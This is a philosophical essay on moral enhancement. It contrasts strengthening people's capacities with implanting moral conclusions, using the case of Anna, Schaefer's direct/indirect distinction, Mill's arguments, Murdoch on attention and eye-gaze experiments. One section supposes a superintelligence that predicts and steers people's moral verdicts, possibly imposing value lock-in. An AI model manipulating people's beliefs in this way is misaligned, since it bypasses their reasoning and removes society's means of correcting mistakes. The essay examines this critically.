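# Improving people's moral capacities versus giving them moral conclusions

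## Two ways to make people morally better

Moral enhancement is any deliberate attempt to improve a person's moral judgement, motives or conduct. Parents, schools and religions have always attempted it. Since about 2008, philosophers have argued over newer means, first drugs and brain stimulation and more recently AI. One way to improve people morally is to strengthen the abilities they use to judge and act, and leave them to reach their own views. Another is to give them the right views directly.

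Suppose Anna earns a good salary in a rich country. She looks after her parents and lends money to friends in trouble, but she believes she owes nothing to distant strangers because she has not harmed them, and she thinks failing to help people is different from harming them. Someone who thinks Anna is mistaken, and has the means to intervene, could implant the belief that she owes a tenth of her income to people in extreme poverty. Alternatively, the person could improve Anna's abilities and let her reach her own conclusion. With wider attention, she would notice the reports of famine that she now scrolls past. Deeper empathy would give her a more vivid sense of what hunger is like for the people in those reports, and sharper reasoning would help her test her distinction between harming and not helping. A stronger will would help her do whatever she had already decided to do.

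Anna might conclude that she owes a tenth or a half, or she might keep thinking she owes nothing and defend that view with better arguments than before. Strengthening her will is different because it doesn't have to change her belief at all. If she sticks more firmly to her principles, she may give less than she did when a charity collector could embarrass her into giving.

Moral capacities are abilities that people use in judging or acting morally, such as attention, empathy, reasoning and impulse control. These abilities need not be specifically moral. Pavarini, McKeown and Singh (2018) argue in *Smarter Than Thou, Holier Than Thou* that improving an apparently neutral ability such as attention span can improve moral behaviour. A moral conclusion is a particular value, principle or verdict, such as "eating meat is wrong" or Anna's view about strangers. The enhancer is whoever designs or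 carries out the enhancement, which could be a state, a doctor, a teacher, an AI, or Anna herself if she takes a pill on her own initiative.

A stronger capacity does not automatically make a better person. *Moral Neuroenhancement* (2017), a handbook chapter on changing moral traits through the brain, distinguishes two senses of "enhancement". In the first, a capacity improves when it does more of what it normally does, as when sight picks out objects at a greater distance. In the second, which the chapter prefers, the person must become a better moral agent, or there must at least be good reason to expect this. The broad definition above depends only on the attempt, so an enhancer who deepens Anna's empathy but makes her a worse judge of what to do has tried moral enhancement and failed.

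### The debate since 2008

Critics of biomedical enhancement had often objected that it helps the enhanced at other people's expense. For example, someone who takes a drug to become cleverer gets a job instead of someone else. In *Moral Enhancement*, Douglas (2008) gave the counter-example of people who use biomedical means to acquire better motives, since on any plausible moral theory other people tend to benefit when someone's motives improve.

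Moral theories disagree about which motives are good. Some philosophers prize correct reasoning and others prize sympathy. Douglas avoids this dispute by considering only the weakening of certain "counter-moral emotions", which either interfere with both reasoning and sympathy or are plainly bad motives in themselves. Weakening them would sometimes count as an improvement whichever plausible theory is right. The examples are a strong aversion to certain racial groups and the impulse towards violent aggression, though impulsive aggression may be exactly what the situation requires of a bystander who sees one person attack another in the street. Douglas concludes only that someone who freely takes a pill to weaken such an emotion, for the best of reasons and without side effects, probably does nothing wrong. This approach comes close to improving people without taking sides in a live moral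 dispute, but its scope is narrow, and it offers nothing for someone like Anna, who doesn't hate anybody.

In the same year, Persson and Savulescu (2011) summarised their own, much more alarmed argument in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*. They argue that human moral psychology evolved in small groups whose tools affected only their immediate surroundings, whereas technology now gives a few people the power to destroy a great deal. Harming is also easier than helping. Any driver could plough into a crowd on any day, but chances to save as many lives are rare and arise only when something already threatens those lives. Nuclear or biological weapons could permanently end worthwhile life on Earth, and scientific progress is making such weapons available to more people. Persson and Savulescu conclude that humanity urgently needs stronger moral dispositions, above all altruism and a sense of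 justice. Education has improved these only slowly since the time of Confucius and Socrates, so they also want research into genetic and other biological means. They concede that usable techniques may come too late, and they don't expect a drug to be enough on its own. *Moral Hard-Wiring and Moral Enhancement*, a later restatement of the case, gives biomedical means one role among cultural and social measures.

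John Harris, until then an enthusiastic defender of enhancement, thought both proposals picked the wrong target. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, Harris (2010) argues that aversion to a racial group is unlikely to be a brute reaction like some people's aversion to spiders. It probably rests on false beliefs and reckless generalisation, and the obvious remedy is education and better reasoning, perhaps with some general cognitive enhancement. A drug that dulled strong aversions might also dull the ones morality needs, such as the aversion to a person who tortures those we love. Harris also worries about freedom. He takes from Milton's *Paradise Lost* the idea that human beings must remain "free to fall", since a person who cannot do wrong shows no virtue in doing right. Finally, he argues that malice is only one source of catastrophe, and that making people cleverer would protect us better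 than making them kinder against others, such as epidemics, asteroids and incompetence.

Douglas (2011), in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, points out that therapists can reduce a fear of spiders by exposing the patient to increasingly spider-like things, without correcting any false beliefs about spiders. Similar treatment might reduce racial aversion, and Douglas cites psychological work in which implicit racial bias did not correlate with holding racial stereotypes. This seems enough to refute the claim that only better reasoning can make people morally better, but not the weaker claim that better reasoning is usually the place to start.

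Another example in the same article is very similar to Anna's case. Someone believes that they ought to do more for the global poor but cannot feel much sympathy, so they set their television to flash disturbing images of poverty, too briefly to notice consciously, and their sympathy grows. Douglas thinks this is plausibly a moral enhancement and doubts that it is wrong, even though it doesn't improve the person's reasoning. The example is persuasive partly because the viewer already holds the conclusion and chose the method. Showing Anna the same images without telling her would seem much worse.

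By 2016 the two sides had moved closer together, and Harris accepted in *How to be Good* that they were not so far apart. They still disagreed about freedom, largely over the God Machine, an imaginary computer that blocks decisions to commit atrocities. Much of the remaining disagreement, though, concerned people who feel little for the global poor. Harris says that such people may need help but that their problem is not a moral one, because it is enough to know what is right and that one ought to do it. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, Persson and Savulescu (2016) reply that people can suffer from akrasia, or weakness of will, which means acting against one's own considered judgement. Harris accepts that akrasia exists but says it calls for something like "stiffening the sinews", not moral enhancement. Persson and Savulescu argue that this metaphor can only mean strengthening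 motivation. In their view, akratic people know what they ought to do but are not motivated strongly enough to do it, and more sympathy would help. In a rejoinder, *Moral Blindness*, Harris (2016) distinguishes ensuring that someone's morality improves from making the person more motivated to be moral, which is the distinction that matters most here.

Anna is not akratic, because she lives by what she believes. Persson and Savulescu (2017), in *The Duty to be Morally Enhanced*, say that a moral enhancement must strengthen a person's disposition to try to do what she thinks she ought to do, for its own sake. An enhancement that did only this would leave Anna's donations unchanged, even if it worked perfectly. But they also say that moral enhancement consists in strengthening altruism and the sense of justice, which might well change what Anna thinks. The two descriptions pick out much the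 same treatment for an akratic person, but not for Anna.

Persson and Savulescu answer that motivation and reasoning have to work together. Reasoning settles how far altruism should extend and which theory of justice is correct. However, they firmly expect reasoning to lead people to reject the doctrine that doing harm is harder to justify than failing to benefit, and to accept that well-off people have heavy duties towards the poor. Anna defends her view with a version of that doctrine.

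Nobody in this exchange proposes to implant a verdict like the one about a tenth of Anna's income. But Persson and Savulescu expect better reasoning to lead people to views they themselves already hold, as Harris does in the case of racism. This isn't dishonest, since one would hope that good reasoning tends to lead to true views. Still, an enhancer who works only on capacities may have a conclusion in mind.

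Cherry and Fan (2026), in *Human Enhancement, Bioethics, and Moral Diversity*, introduce a review by Ana Iltis and colleagues that found little agreement in the literature on moral enhancement, even on basic definitions. Some authors tie moral enhancement to a specific goal, such as more prosocial behaviour, while others want to improve conduct without specifying what is right or good. Schaefer (2015), in *Direct vs. Indirect Moral Enhancement*, makes roughly the same distinction between direct and indirect methods.

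### Why a superintelligence sharpens the question

None of the drugs in this debate could install a belief as specific as "I owe a tenth of my income". Douglas thought in 2008 that researchers might develop biomedical technology to act on simple emotional drives within the next hundred years or so, but doubted that neuroscientists would properly understand the basis of a belief in Kant's categorical imperative by then. As long as enhancers have only imprecise tools, they are not entirely free to choose between improving people's capacities and giving them conclusions.

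AI makes the distinction between these two ways matter again, because it can influence people through language, which can give them a conclusion as easily as it can exercise a capacity. To a small extent, this is already happening. *Limitations of Computational Morality* (Richter, 2026) notes that people use chatbots for moral orientation, mostly without talking about it, and that such systems can influence people's moral judgement without their being aware of it.

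A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field, including predicting and influencing people. *AI as IA* (2025), on using AI to extend human intellect, considers superintelligent moral advisers whom people might consult as they now consult experts. Such an AI could presumably also find the argument or story that would move Anna in particular, and perhaps a direct intervention on her brain that would do the same.

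Suppose the enhancer is also benevolent. It might want people to be good and to become so by their own judgement. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025), which examines language models as moral assistants, holds that real moral enhancement takes much more than coming to know the right thing to do. If Anna wakes up with a new belief, she has a conclusion but doesn't understand the reasons for it. She cannot explain why it is a tenth rather than a fifth, and she has little to go on in cases the enhancer did not foresee. If the enhancer was wrong, she will struggle to discover the mistake. Improving only her capacities seems to satisfy both wishes, because Anna becomes better at morality and still reaches her own conclusions.

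A schoolteacher who sharpens Anna's reasoning has only a vague idea what she will conclude. A superintelligence, however, might know in advance that deeper empathy would lead her to give a tenth, and that sharper reasoning alone would leave her giving nothing. Its choice of which capacity to improve would then look a lot like choosing her conclusion for her.

It would also have the power to do this to everyone. Modern societies contain a lasting variety of reasonable moral views, which is known as moral pluralism. Kudlek (2022), in *Towards a systematic evaluation of moral bioenhancement*, records the worry that moral enhancement could favour some of these views over others, even where it does not produce a single moral judgement. Cherry and Fan describe a cruder danger, that people in authority will use such methods to reprogram citizens who disagree with them. The extreme outcome is value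 lock-in, in which one set of values becomes so entrenched that later correction is very unlikely. If an enhancer with that much power had implanted its favourite conclusions in everyone a few centuries ago, and made them permanent, there might have been nobody left to object to the mistaken ones.

Whether a benevolent AI can have both things by improving capacities alone depends on questions that Anna's case leaves open. What separates a capacity from a conclusion, if caring about suffering already inclines a person towards some verdicts and away from others? The answer may differ between attention, empathy, reasoning and strength of will. Would improving any one of these leave Anna free to keep thinking that she owes nothing? If an enhancer foresees the result of every intervention, can it improve capacities without in effect giving people conclusions? And if it improved a whole society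 at once, would people still disagree about what they owe to strangers, and would it matter if they stopped?

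## Where the line is drawn, and the case for it

### Design, not technology

Schaefer draws the line between capacities and conclusions by defining two kinds of moral enhancement. A direct moral enhancement is "designed to bring someone's beliefs, motives, and/or actions in line with" the enhancer's own idea of what is morally correct. An indirect moral enhancement is designed so that people "more reliably produce the morally correct ideas, motives, and/or actions", but the enhancer does not specify what these are. Because the definitions depend on what the enhancement is designed to do, a pill and a lesson can be the same kind of enhancement, and two doctors who prescribe the same pill can be providing different kinds.

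Both definitions use the word "designed", so the line depends on what the enhancer is trying to bring about. Someone who uses a drug to convince people that eating meat is wrong performs a direct enhancement even if it isn't wrong.

Schaefer counts a drug that improves reasoning as indirect enhancement, even though it alters the brain without any effort from the person taking it, because the doctor isn't trying to instil a particular moral view. Treatment for addiction can also count as indirect, as long as it helps people act on their own considered judgement. But a teacher who drills principles into a class and allows no questions is performing direct enhancement, even without drugs or advanced technology.

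The two kinds of enhancer also check different things afterwards. One who wants Anna to give a tenth of her income would look at her bank statements, while one who wants to improve her reasoning would see whether she now notices contradictions she used to miss. Schaefer's doctoral thesis, *Moral Enhancement and Moral Disagreement* (2014), sets out the position at greater length. It argues that an indirect enhancer may not call the enhancement a failure if someone starts stealing afterwards, or a success if they become unusually kind. Both judgements rely on the enhancer's own moral views, and the next version of the programme would then impose those views on people. The enhancer can test only whether the person's ways of thinking have changed as intended, so there is no direct way to confirm that anybody has become morally better.

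So an indirect enhancer has to believe in advance that certain ways of thinking, such as being consistent and unbiased, tend to bring people closer to the moral truth. Because this is a substantive commitment, Schaefer avoids calling the two approaches "substantive" and "procedural". He compares disputes about which ways of thinking work to disputes about teaching methods, and sees more hope of settling them than of settling disputes about morality itself. That seems right for spotting contradictions, but less so for emotions. Schaefer doubts that anyone could say what it means for emotions to work well without first deciding which moral judgements they ought to produce.

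### Acting on the brain and acting through the mind

Focquaert and Schermer (2015), in *Moral Enhancement: Do Means Matter Morally?*, use "direct" and "indirect" differently from Schaefer. They call an intervention direct if it aims to change the brain's structure and functioning, and thereby how a person thinks and behaves. An indirect intervention aims to change thought and behaviour, and changes the brain as a result. Drugs and deep brain stimulation, which delivers an electric current through implanted electrodes, are direct, while education and talking therapy are indirect. A drug that improves reasoning is therefore direct for Focquaert and Schermer but indirect for Schaefer. The table below uses Schaefer's distinction for its columns and Focquaert and Schermer's for its rows.

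| | Aims at a particular moral conclusion | Aims at better judgement, whatever the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on the brain | A drug to make people share the enhancer's view of what they owe strangers | A drug to improve reasoning |
| Acts through the mind | Propaganda, or moral lessons that allow no questions | Lessons in how to think through a moral problem |

Critics in the Brains Blog's online symposium on the article criticized the brain/mind contrast. Christoph Bublitz (2015) objected that every intervention, including talking, works by changing the brain. If anything, watching psychedelic patterns on a screen acts more directly than swallowing a drug that causes similar visions, because the body has to digest the drug first. Focquaert and Schermer agreed and called the contrast "ontologically meaningless".

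For Focquaert and Schermer, the distinction between direct and indirect interventions matters only as a rough guide to whether the person takes an active part in the change. Cognitive behavioural therapy works only if the patient keeps making an effort, and the patient can stop, whereas deep brain stimulation works without the patient's effort. But the guide is not very reliable. Elizabeth Shaw (2015) imagined a weekly injection that slightly strengthened empathy each time, which would leave plenty of room for second thoughts. A subliminal message leaves none, even though it acts through the mind. Simon Gaus (2015) added that if taking an active part requires knowing what is going on, most moral education would count as passive, since children rarely know that someone is trying to improve them. In their reply to Shaw, Focquaert and Schermer said that they would rather stop using the words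 "direct" and "indirect". From here on, this report uses the two words in Schaefer's sense.

Active participation still matters, though, and Schaefer's distinction doesn't capture it. Focquaert and Schermer describe a 62-year-old man with Parkinson's disease who became euphoric and uninhibited after deep brain stimulation. He took out several mortgages to buy houses, got into car accidents, and denied that his personality had changed. With the stimulation switched off, he admitted that his judgement had been impaired. An intervention that aimed only at better reasoning could also change people in ways they fail to notice. If a friend slipped a reasoning drug into Anna's coffee, the enhancement would be indirect, but the friend would still have wronged her. Kudlek takes from Earp and colleagues the suggestion that a drug should only assist someone already engaged in moral learning.

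### From inputs to action

A simple model of moral judgement helps show where capacities end and conclusions begin. A person notices some facts and overlooks others, and accepts some general moral premises. They reason from these facts and premises to a verdict, then use self-control to act on it despite temptation.

In Anna's case, the facts are mostly about her parents and friends, and one of the premises is her distinction between harming and not helping. Her verdict is that she owes distant strangers nothing, and she has enough control to usually act on it.

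Attention comes first, determining which facts a person considers. Empathy makes some of those facts vivid, but it may also change how much weight she gives to other people's suffering. Reasoning draws out what follows from the facts and her premises. She can also use it to test the premises, as Anna does when she applies her distinction to new cases and dislikes the answers. Impulse control operates after she has reached a verdict and doesn't need to change it.

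Someone who implants a conclusion skips all this. A subtler enhancer could implant a premise instead, such as "one must prevent suffering wherever one can do so cheaply", and leave Anna's reasoning alone. She would then reach the tenth by valid steps. Schaefer rejects this strategy because intuitions and emotions are part of the material that reasoning works on, so an enhancer who alters them to get a certain result is manipulating the reasoning as well. There is also no reason to think that the enhancer's basic intuitions are more reliable than the other person's. This last argument assumes that the two are roughly equal as judges. A superintelligence might be a better judge of most things than Anna, though it's hard to see how anyone could independently check that it was a better judge of basic values.

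The model is too tidy. Focquaert and Schermer define moral capacities as the cognitive, affective and motivational capacities that moral decisions and behaviour require, and they cite brain-imaging research in which these are closely intertwined. Feelings affect which premises seem plausible, and a good argument can redirect attention. Still, the model makes it easy to see how an enhancer could change a verdict without acting directly on the verdict or the premises. Suppose Anna starts paying more attention to where her savings go and discovers that a company she part-owns is draining a village's wells. Her premises and logic haven't changed, but she now sees that she is harming distant strangers by her own standards, and she has to conclude that she owes them something.

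### Three kinds of neutrality

An enhancer who improves only capacities might claim to be neutral between moral views, which could mean at least three things. Neutrality of aim means the enhancer is not trying to bring about a particular moral conclusion. Neutrality of justification means the reasons for the intervention do not assume that any disputed moral conclusion is true. Neutrality of effect means the intervention does not change the share of people who hold each moral conclusion.

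Suppose a town has 1,000 adults, of whom 600 agree with Anna and 400 think they owe strangers a good deal. The council offers a course in logic, on the grounds that people with contradictory beliefs must be wrong about something. A year later, the split is 450 to 550. The council was neutral in aim, because it didn't care which side gained, and its reason for offering the course didn't presuppose an answer. But the effect was not neutral, because Anna's side lost 150 people.

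Schaefer expects this kind of effect. A more reasonable population may converge on some questions because some ideas are more coherent than others, and moral progress would be impossible if people never gave up any ideas. The approach is still indirect as long as nobody presupposes which ideas will go. It's hard to see what else a defender of capacities could say. Unless it improved self-control, a capacity enhancement that never changed anyone's conclusions would look like a waste of money. It would also be strange to insist that an enhancement leave the balance of opinion unchanged. To guarantee a 600–400 split, the council would have to look for a course that preserved it, and would then be choosing courses by the conclusions they led to.

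A neutral aim usually has a neutral justification, but not always. An enhancer might strengthen everyone's empathy because it believes suffering is the only thing that matters morally, yet be content for people to reach any verdict. Its aim is neutral, but its justification rests on a view that many philosophers reject. Conversely, a government might have good neutral reasons for teaching logic but teach it only because it expects the pupils to vote for more foreign aid.

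The "neutrality condition" in Schaefer's thesis applies to the goals of an enhancement. A completely neutral justification for one seems out of reach because, as Schaefer admits, some religious believers reject parts of what he counts as good reasoning, and so do dialetheists, philosophers who think that some contradictions are true. He answers that claims about which ways of thinking are reliable are more like claims about history or science than claims about values. If he is right, the logic course is still neutral in the sense defined above, which rules out only disputed moral conclusions.

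### Would an opponent have done the same?

Intentions are hard to observe, but one way to test them is to ask whether the enhancer would have chosen the same intervention if it had held the opposite moral view but the same beliefs about how minds work. The council passes, because contradictions would have been a sign of error whichever side it was on. The person who implants the belief about a tenth fails, because someone who thought Anna owed nothing would have left her alone.

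Schaefer has a harder example, which he uses for a different purpose. An enhancer lives in a society that accepts slavery and abhors abolitionism, and she shares both attitudes. She discovers that the best procedure she knows for improving moral judgement, "process X", turns people into abolitionists, so she makes small changes to it until it no longer does. She fails the test, because an abolitionist in her position would have left process X as it was.

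Schaefer is surprisingly lenient with the slave society's enhancer. He would let an enhancer revise a process in light of its results if three conditions are met. The people who will undergo the enhancement must agree beforehand that the results would be worse, the process must still rest mainly on reasons that don't appeal to results, and the results must look immensely bad. She meets all three. He concedes that people would then reject abolition for the wrong sort of reasons, but hopes that the rest of process X would gradually correct the mistake over generations. He also doubts that such revisions would be needed in practice.

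The example seems a better argument against the exception than for it. Agreement gives no protection when all respectable opinion is mistaken, and the slaves were presumably not among those consulted. On the other hand, a complete ban on looking at results would be odd. If the graduates of a reasoning course regularly turned to theft, most people would suspect that the course had damaged their reasoning, much as they would distrust a thermometer that read forty degrees in the snow.

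One problem with the test is that no intervention passes if one changes enough of the enhancer's outlook. Someone who believed that moral truth comes only from scripture, for example, would probably not have put on a course in logic. The test works best when one reverses only the verdict in dispute. A worse problem is that opponents can choose the same intervention for opposite reasons. Persson and Savulescu expect better reasoning to count against Anna's view, while a libertarian might expect it to show that she is right. Both might pay for the same logic course, each hoping it will support their own side, and both would pass the test although neither has a neutral aim. This is perhaps less worrying than it looks, because neither sponsor's hopes would affect what the pupils learned.

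### The enhancer who wants altruists

Schaefer discusses an enhancer who thinks that altruism is good and that the best way to produce it is to improve certain forms of reasoning. The enhancer doesn't implant anything, and people go on thinking for themselves.

Suppose a course designer tests ten exercises on volunteers and keeps the three after which they give the most to charity. One of the three trains people to notice when they treat similar cases differently. She drops an exercise that trains people to notice when a principle demands more than anyone could do. Anna takes the course, gets better at a real skill, and decides to give a tenth of her income to charity.

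Schaefer would still call this direct enhancement, for two reasons. First, the enhancer will define good reasoning narrowly, as whatever leads to her own view, which risks making everyone think alike. Second, she chose the exercises for the conclusions they produce and not for their merits as reasoning. If the exercise on similar cases had made people meaner, she would have dropped it, however sound it was. She also fails the test, since an enhancer who thought altruism overrated would have kept different exercises.

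A teacher with no views on altruism might choose the same three exercises because they are the best three. Anna would sit through the same lessons and end up with the same belief for the same reasons, but this time the enhancement would be indirect. The only difference is why the teacher chose the exercises, and in a single case it's not obvious why Anna should care about that.

The difference between the two teachers matters more as a policy, because they handle mistakes differently. Suppose the altruistic teacher overestimates how much people owe to strangers. She will keep choosing exercises that lead to her view, and if a better exercise exposed her mistake, she would count that exercise as a failure. The neutral teacher would have no reason to drop it.

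### Three arguments from Mill

The case for preferring indirect enhancement comes largely from John Stuart Mill, whose *On Liberty* defends the freedom to hold and argue for unpopular opinions. Schaefer uses it to argue against programmes that would change a large part of a society through compulsion, subsidy or schooling, not against someone privately taking a pill to bring their feelings into line with their considered beliefs.

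One argument against direct moral enhancement is that it makes the enhancers' mistakes harder to correct. When a government builds a road in the wrong place, there are still people to complain. A direct enhancement programme works by reducing the number of people who disagree with it, and these are the people who might have shown that it was mistaken. Mill wanted to ensure that "the means of setting it right are kept constantly at hand". The argument doesn't require optimism about moral progress, since someone who thinks that morals have declined since their grandparents' day should also want mistakes to be correctable. Enhancing only part of the population wouldn't help much because, as Schaefer argues, an enhanced majority could form a party and keep control of a democracy in perpetuity.

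A natural reply is to install only values that no reasonable person disputes. The philosopher David DeGrazia proposes that public policy on moral enhancement should stick to points on which reasonable moral views, from socialism to libertarianism, overlap. Parents and individual adults could choose more freely. He thinks these views already agree that many traits are moral defects, including sadism, prejudice against outsiders, weakness of will, impulsive violence and an inability to focus on unpleasant realities such as starving children.

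Schaefer answers that the agreement disappears once someone has to fill in the details. Almost everyone favours altruism, but people disagree about how much of it morality demands and whose idea of well-being the altruist should promote. Anyone using a precise tool to enhance altruism has to build in some answer to these questions. Schaefer adds that enhancing a trait can affect other judgements too. For example, people who become more willing to make sacrifices for the greater good may start to demand them from others.

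This is persuasive about altruism but much less so about sadism. It's hard to believe that society would lose valuable dissent if nobody enjoyed cruelty. However, the reply offers little support for installing values. Several defects on DeGrazia's list, such as weakness of will and inattention, are weak capacities rather than mistaken conclusions, and an enhancer could treat them indirectly. And since libertarianism counts as reasonable, the list doesn't justify implanting in Anna the belief about a tenth.

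Much also depends on who decides what is reasonable. DeGrazia excludes neo-Nazism and apartheid, but grants that "reasonable" is very difficult to define without begging the question. In Schaefer's slave society, the same procedure might well have excluded the abolitionists. The wider literature hasn't settled the matter. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* (Specker, Focquaert and colleagues, 2014) reviews 85 articles and sorts the arguments into six clusters, one of which is about whether people could ever agree on what moral enhancement should involve.

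Mill also thought people should form their opinions by reasoning, not accept them on someone else's authority. Schaefer, like Socrates, thinks this is good in itself and not only as a way of getting the right answers. If everyone agreed, people would have little reason to think or talk about what they owe each other. Staged debates would be a poor substitute, because nobody taking part would seriously consider that they might be wrong. Consent doesn't entirely solve this problem. *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* argues that techniques aimed at people's attitudes bypass their reasoning even when they have agreed to the treatment.

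Schaefer exempts ordinary argument from all three objections, even though it can technically be a direct enhancement. A friend who tries to argue Anna into giving a tenth, for example, wants to bring her beliefs into line with his own. But an honest argument changes Anna's mind only if she examines and accepts it, and a better argument can always change her mind back. The exemption holds only where people are free to argue on every side, so it would lapse if a state allowed arguments only for the views it preferred.

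Those who fear that humanity will destroy itself can reply that a morally stagnant society is better than no society at all. If the only objection is that reasoning is valuable, this reply seems decisive, but it is weaker against the argument from fallibility. Like Mill, Schaefer points to Marcus Aurelius, a wise Roman emperor who persecuted Christians because he believed that society would fall apart without unity of doctrine. He had no good evidence for this, and people who suppress dissent have often thought that the stakes were this high. A society that escapes one catastrophe by giving up its ability to correct its morals may be unable to avoid the next. Schaefer concedes that his objections may not be decisive if direct enhancement is necessary for human survival, but anyone who would accept value lock-in on those grounds needs very good evidence that it is necessary.

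The remaining argument concerns individuality. Mill wrote that people who let others form their character are like steam-engines. Schaefer objects that direct enhancement replaces the person's will with the enhancer's, so the resulting values are not really the person's own. The usual reply is that everyone's values have outside causes. Anna didn't choose her genes, her parents or her country, and in another family she might have grown up giving a tenth without thinking about it.

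Schaefer responds with two cases. In one, Alex punches Ben because she intensely dislikes him. In the other, she punches him because Carlos has compelled her to with a mind-control device. Both punches have causes outside Alex, but few people would hold her equally responsible for them. Shaw makes a similar point with a more realistic example. A natural fall in certain hormones might make a woman less fond of taking risks, but this wouldn't necessarily make her less autonomous. If someone manipulated her by altering her hormones without her consent, that person would have failed to respect her, even if the change in her was the same.

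So outside causes don't excuse manipulation. But these examples don't show that improving people's capacities is acceptable, because that is also deliberate intervention. Parents who teach a child to give to the poor deliberately shape the child's values too, and few people object. Schaefer allows parents more leeway, partly because children have limited autonomy, but this seems to make an exception for parents without explaining why what they do is acceptable.

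His better point is that indirect enhancement only loosely connects what the enhancer wants to what the person ends up valuing. The person may come to hold values that the enhancer strongly disagrees with, because better deliberation has corrected the enhancer's mistakes. Kudlek accepts that this would remove the threat to healthy disagreement, but only if indirect enhancement improves reasoning without committing people to specific beliefs. A human teacher can meet this condition somewhat more easily because they don't know where Anna's improved reasoning will take her.

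## Attention and empathy: what enters a moral judgement

Suppose two councillors have to decide whether to close a village school, and one has spent the morning with the accounts and the other with the parents. They could hold the same principles and reason equally well but still vote differently, because they have different things in mind. Attention and empathy both affect what people have in mind when they judge, so an enhancer that changes either may change their verdicts, perhaps in a direction it could have predicted.

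### The mother-in-law who looks again

The best-known philosophical example of attention as a moral ability comes from Iris Murdoch, the novelist and Oxford philosopher. Katsafanas (2024) quotes it at length in *Depth, Articulacy, and the Ego*. A mother, M, thinks her son has married a silly, vulgar girl. But M is honest enough to suspect that she is old-fashioned, perhaps snobbish and certainly jealous, so she decides to look again. Gradually she comes to see her daughter-in-law, D, as refreshingly simple rather than vulgar, and delightfully youthful rather than juvenile. Murdoch lets the reader suppose that D is absent or dead by then, so the change must be in M.

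Nobody has given M a new principle. Presumably she thought all along that vulgarity was a fault and spontaneity a charm, and she has only changed her mind about which of them D has. If M is her own enhancer, she has exercised something like the ability to check her view of a person for jealousy and snobbery.

Attention in this sense may not be neutral, because Murdoch described it as a "just and loving gaze". An honest second look might have confirmed the jealous mother-in-law's view that D was vulgar, and it isn't obvious that Murdoch would have counted that look as attention.

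According to Panizza, in *Attention in Iris Murdoch (1919–1999)*, attention is loving in the sense that its motive is a desire to see the object as it is, without trying to change it. If "loving" means only this, it poses little problem for a neutral enhancer, because M could want very much to see D accurately and still end up disliking her.

Katsafanas thinks Murdoch meant more than this. Nothing in the story shows that M's later view is more accurate, and impartial observers might have agreed with her first impression. Murdoch wrote that M is trying "not just to see D accurately but to see her justly and lovingly". She also called love the source of our greatest errors, and her novels contain characters like Charles in *The Sea, The Sea*, who loves Hartley and cannot make out her wishes even when she states them plainly. Katsafanas concludes that accuracy and love are separate aims that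 can conflict. On his reading, people should first correct the errors that come from inattention, selfishness and crude concepts. Several views of D may still be possible after that, and M should then try for the most loving one.

The last step is a moral instruction. A mother-in-law who thought that indulgence towards vulgar people was ruining the country could take every other step and refuse this one. So nobody can train "just" attention, in this full sense, without taking sides. But an enhancer could still train the rest by teaching M to notice when she is jealous, to remember what D actually did on particular occasions, and to look for evidence against her first impression. It would have to accept the result if M then concluded that D was exactly as bad as she had thought.

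Murdoch would probably have rejected this division. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Iris Murdoch* explains, she denied that people first perceive a shared world of neutral facts and then add their own values to it. She thought that seeing another person clearly was already a moral achievement because it requires silencing one's own ego, which she called "unselfing". If she is right, even the modest training assumes that jealousy distorts M's view of D rather than sharpening it. But hardly anyone disputes this, and people with almost any opinion of D could accept it.

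A more practical problem is that good and bad changes in attention can feel the same to the person having them. Katsafanas imagines Allen, a bored and disaffected man who starts reading incel websites, where men blame women and feminism for their lack of sex. His colleague Martha, who had seemed unremarkable to him, now seems oppressive and demeaning. Allen would say that he now notices things he used to miss, and M could say the same.

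One difference is that M began by suspecting her own motives, whereas Allen read on the websites that his grievances were justified. An enhancer could check for this difference without having any view about Martha. But the check isn't conclusive, because a woman who reads feminist books and comes to see a male colleague as overbearing has also had her grievances confirmed, and she may be right about him.

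### Experiments on where people look

M's second look presumably took months. Psychologists have studied attention in a much cruder sense, as where the eyes point, and have tested whether controlling it can change a moral verdict.

Pärnamets, Johansson and colleagues (2015), in *Biasing moral decisions by exploiting the dynamics of eye gaze*, played people statements such as "Murder is sometimes justifiable" and then showed two answers, such as "sometimes justifiable" and "never justifiable", on either side of a screen. An eye tracker recorded how long each person looked at each answer. In the first experiment, the computer interrupted the 20 participants once they had looked at one answer for at least 750 milliseconds and the other for at least 250. Participants chose the answer they had looked at longer in 59.64% of trials. This shows only that people tend to look at what they are about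 to choose.

In the second experiment, with 20 new participants, the computer secretly picked one answer at random as the target and waited until the person had looked at the target for 750 milliseconds and at the other answer for 250 before asking for a decision. Participants chose the target in 58.21% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. In a third experiment, 21 participants could also answer early if they had made up their minds. In the trials where they didn't, they chose the target 55.37% of the time. Participants rated the issues as fairly important, and those interviewed after the first two experiments hadn't noticed any link between their gaze and the timing. If the result is right, an enhancer could influence someone's moral verdict just by choosing when to ask for it.

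Newell and Le Pelley (2018) tried to repeat the result and found the effect for certain perceptual judgements but not for moral ones. They suggested that the original effect might have come from a flaw in how the experimenters counted trials. If a participant didn't satisfy the gaze rule within three seconds, the trial timed out, and the main analysis left it out. A participant might be certain, for example, that murder is never justifiable. When "never" is the target, she looks at it for a while, glances at the other answer and chooses "never", which counts as a success for the manipulation. When "sometimes" is the target, she barely looks at it, so the trial times out and is left out. She then appears easy to steer, although her view never changed. When Newell and Le Pelley put the timed-out trials back in, the effect on moral judgements disappeared.

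Pärnamets and colleagues had reported that their own effect survived this correction. To reconcile the findings, Falandays and Spivey (2020) repeated the experiment in *Biasing Moral Decisions Using Eye Movements*. Spivey had co-written the original study. They suspected that Newell and Le Pelley's participants already had firm opinions on the reused questions, so they selected 36 moral questions on which students in a pilot survey split roughly evenly. Their 56 participants chose the target in 62.67% of trials when time-outs were excluded and 52.3% when they were included. The lower figure is significantly above chance on a simple test, but only marginally so after allowing for differences between people and between questions. Most of the apparent effect therefore came from leaving out trials, and the rest amounts to about two answers in a hundred, on questions chosen because people were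 undecided.

In *The Power of Attention*, Ghaffari and Fiedler (2018) reached a similar estimate by another method. They showed 100 people the possible answers one at a time, in sequences copied from the eye movements of people who had decided freely. Guiding attention this way changed choices by 1.19% overall. Most of the link between looking and choosing came from people's own developing preferences.

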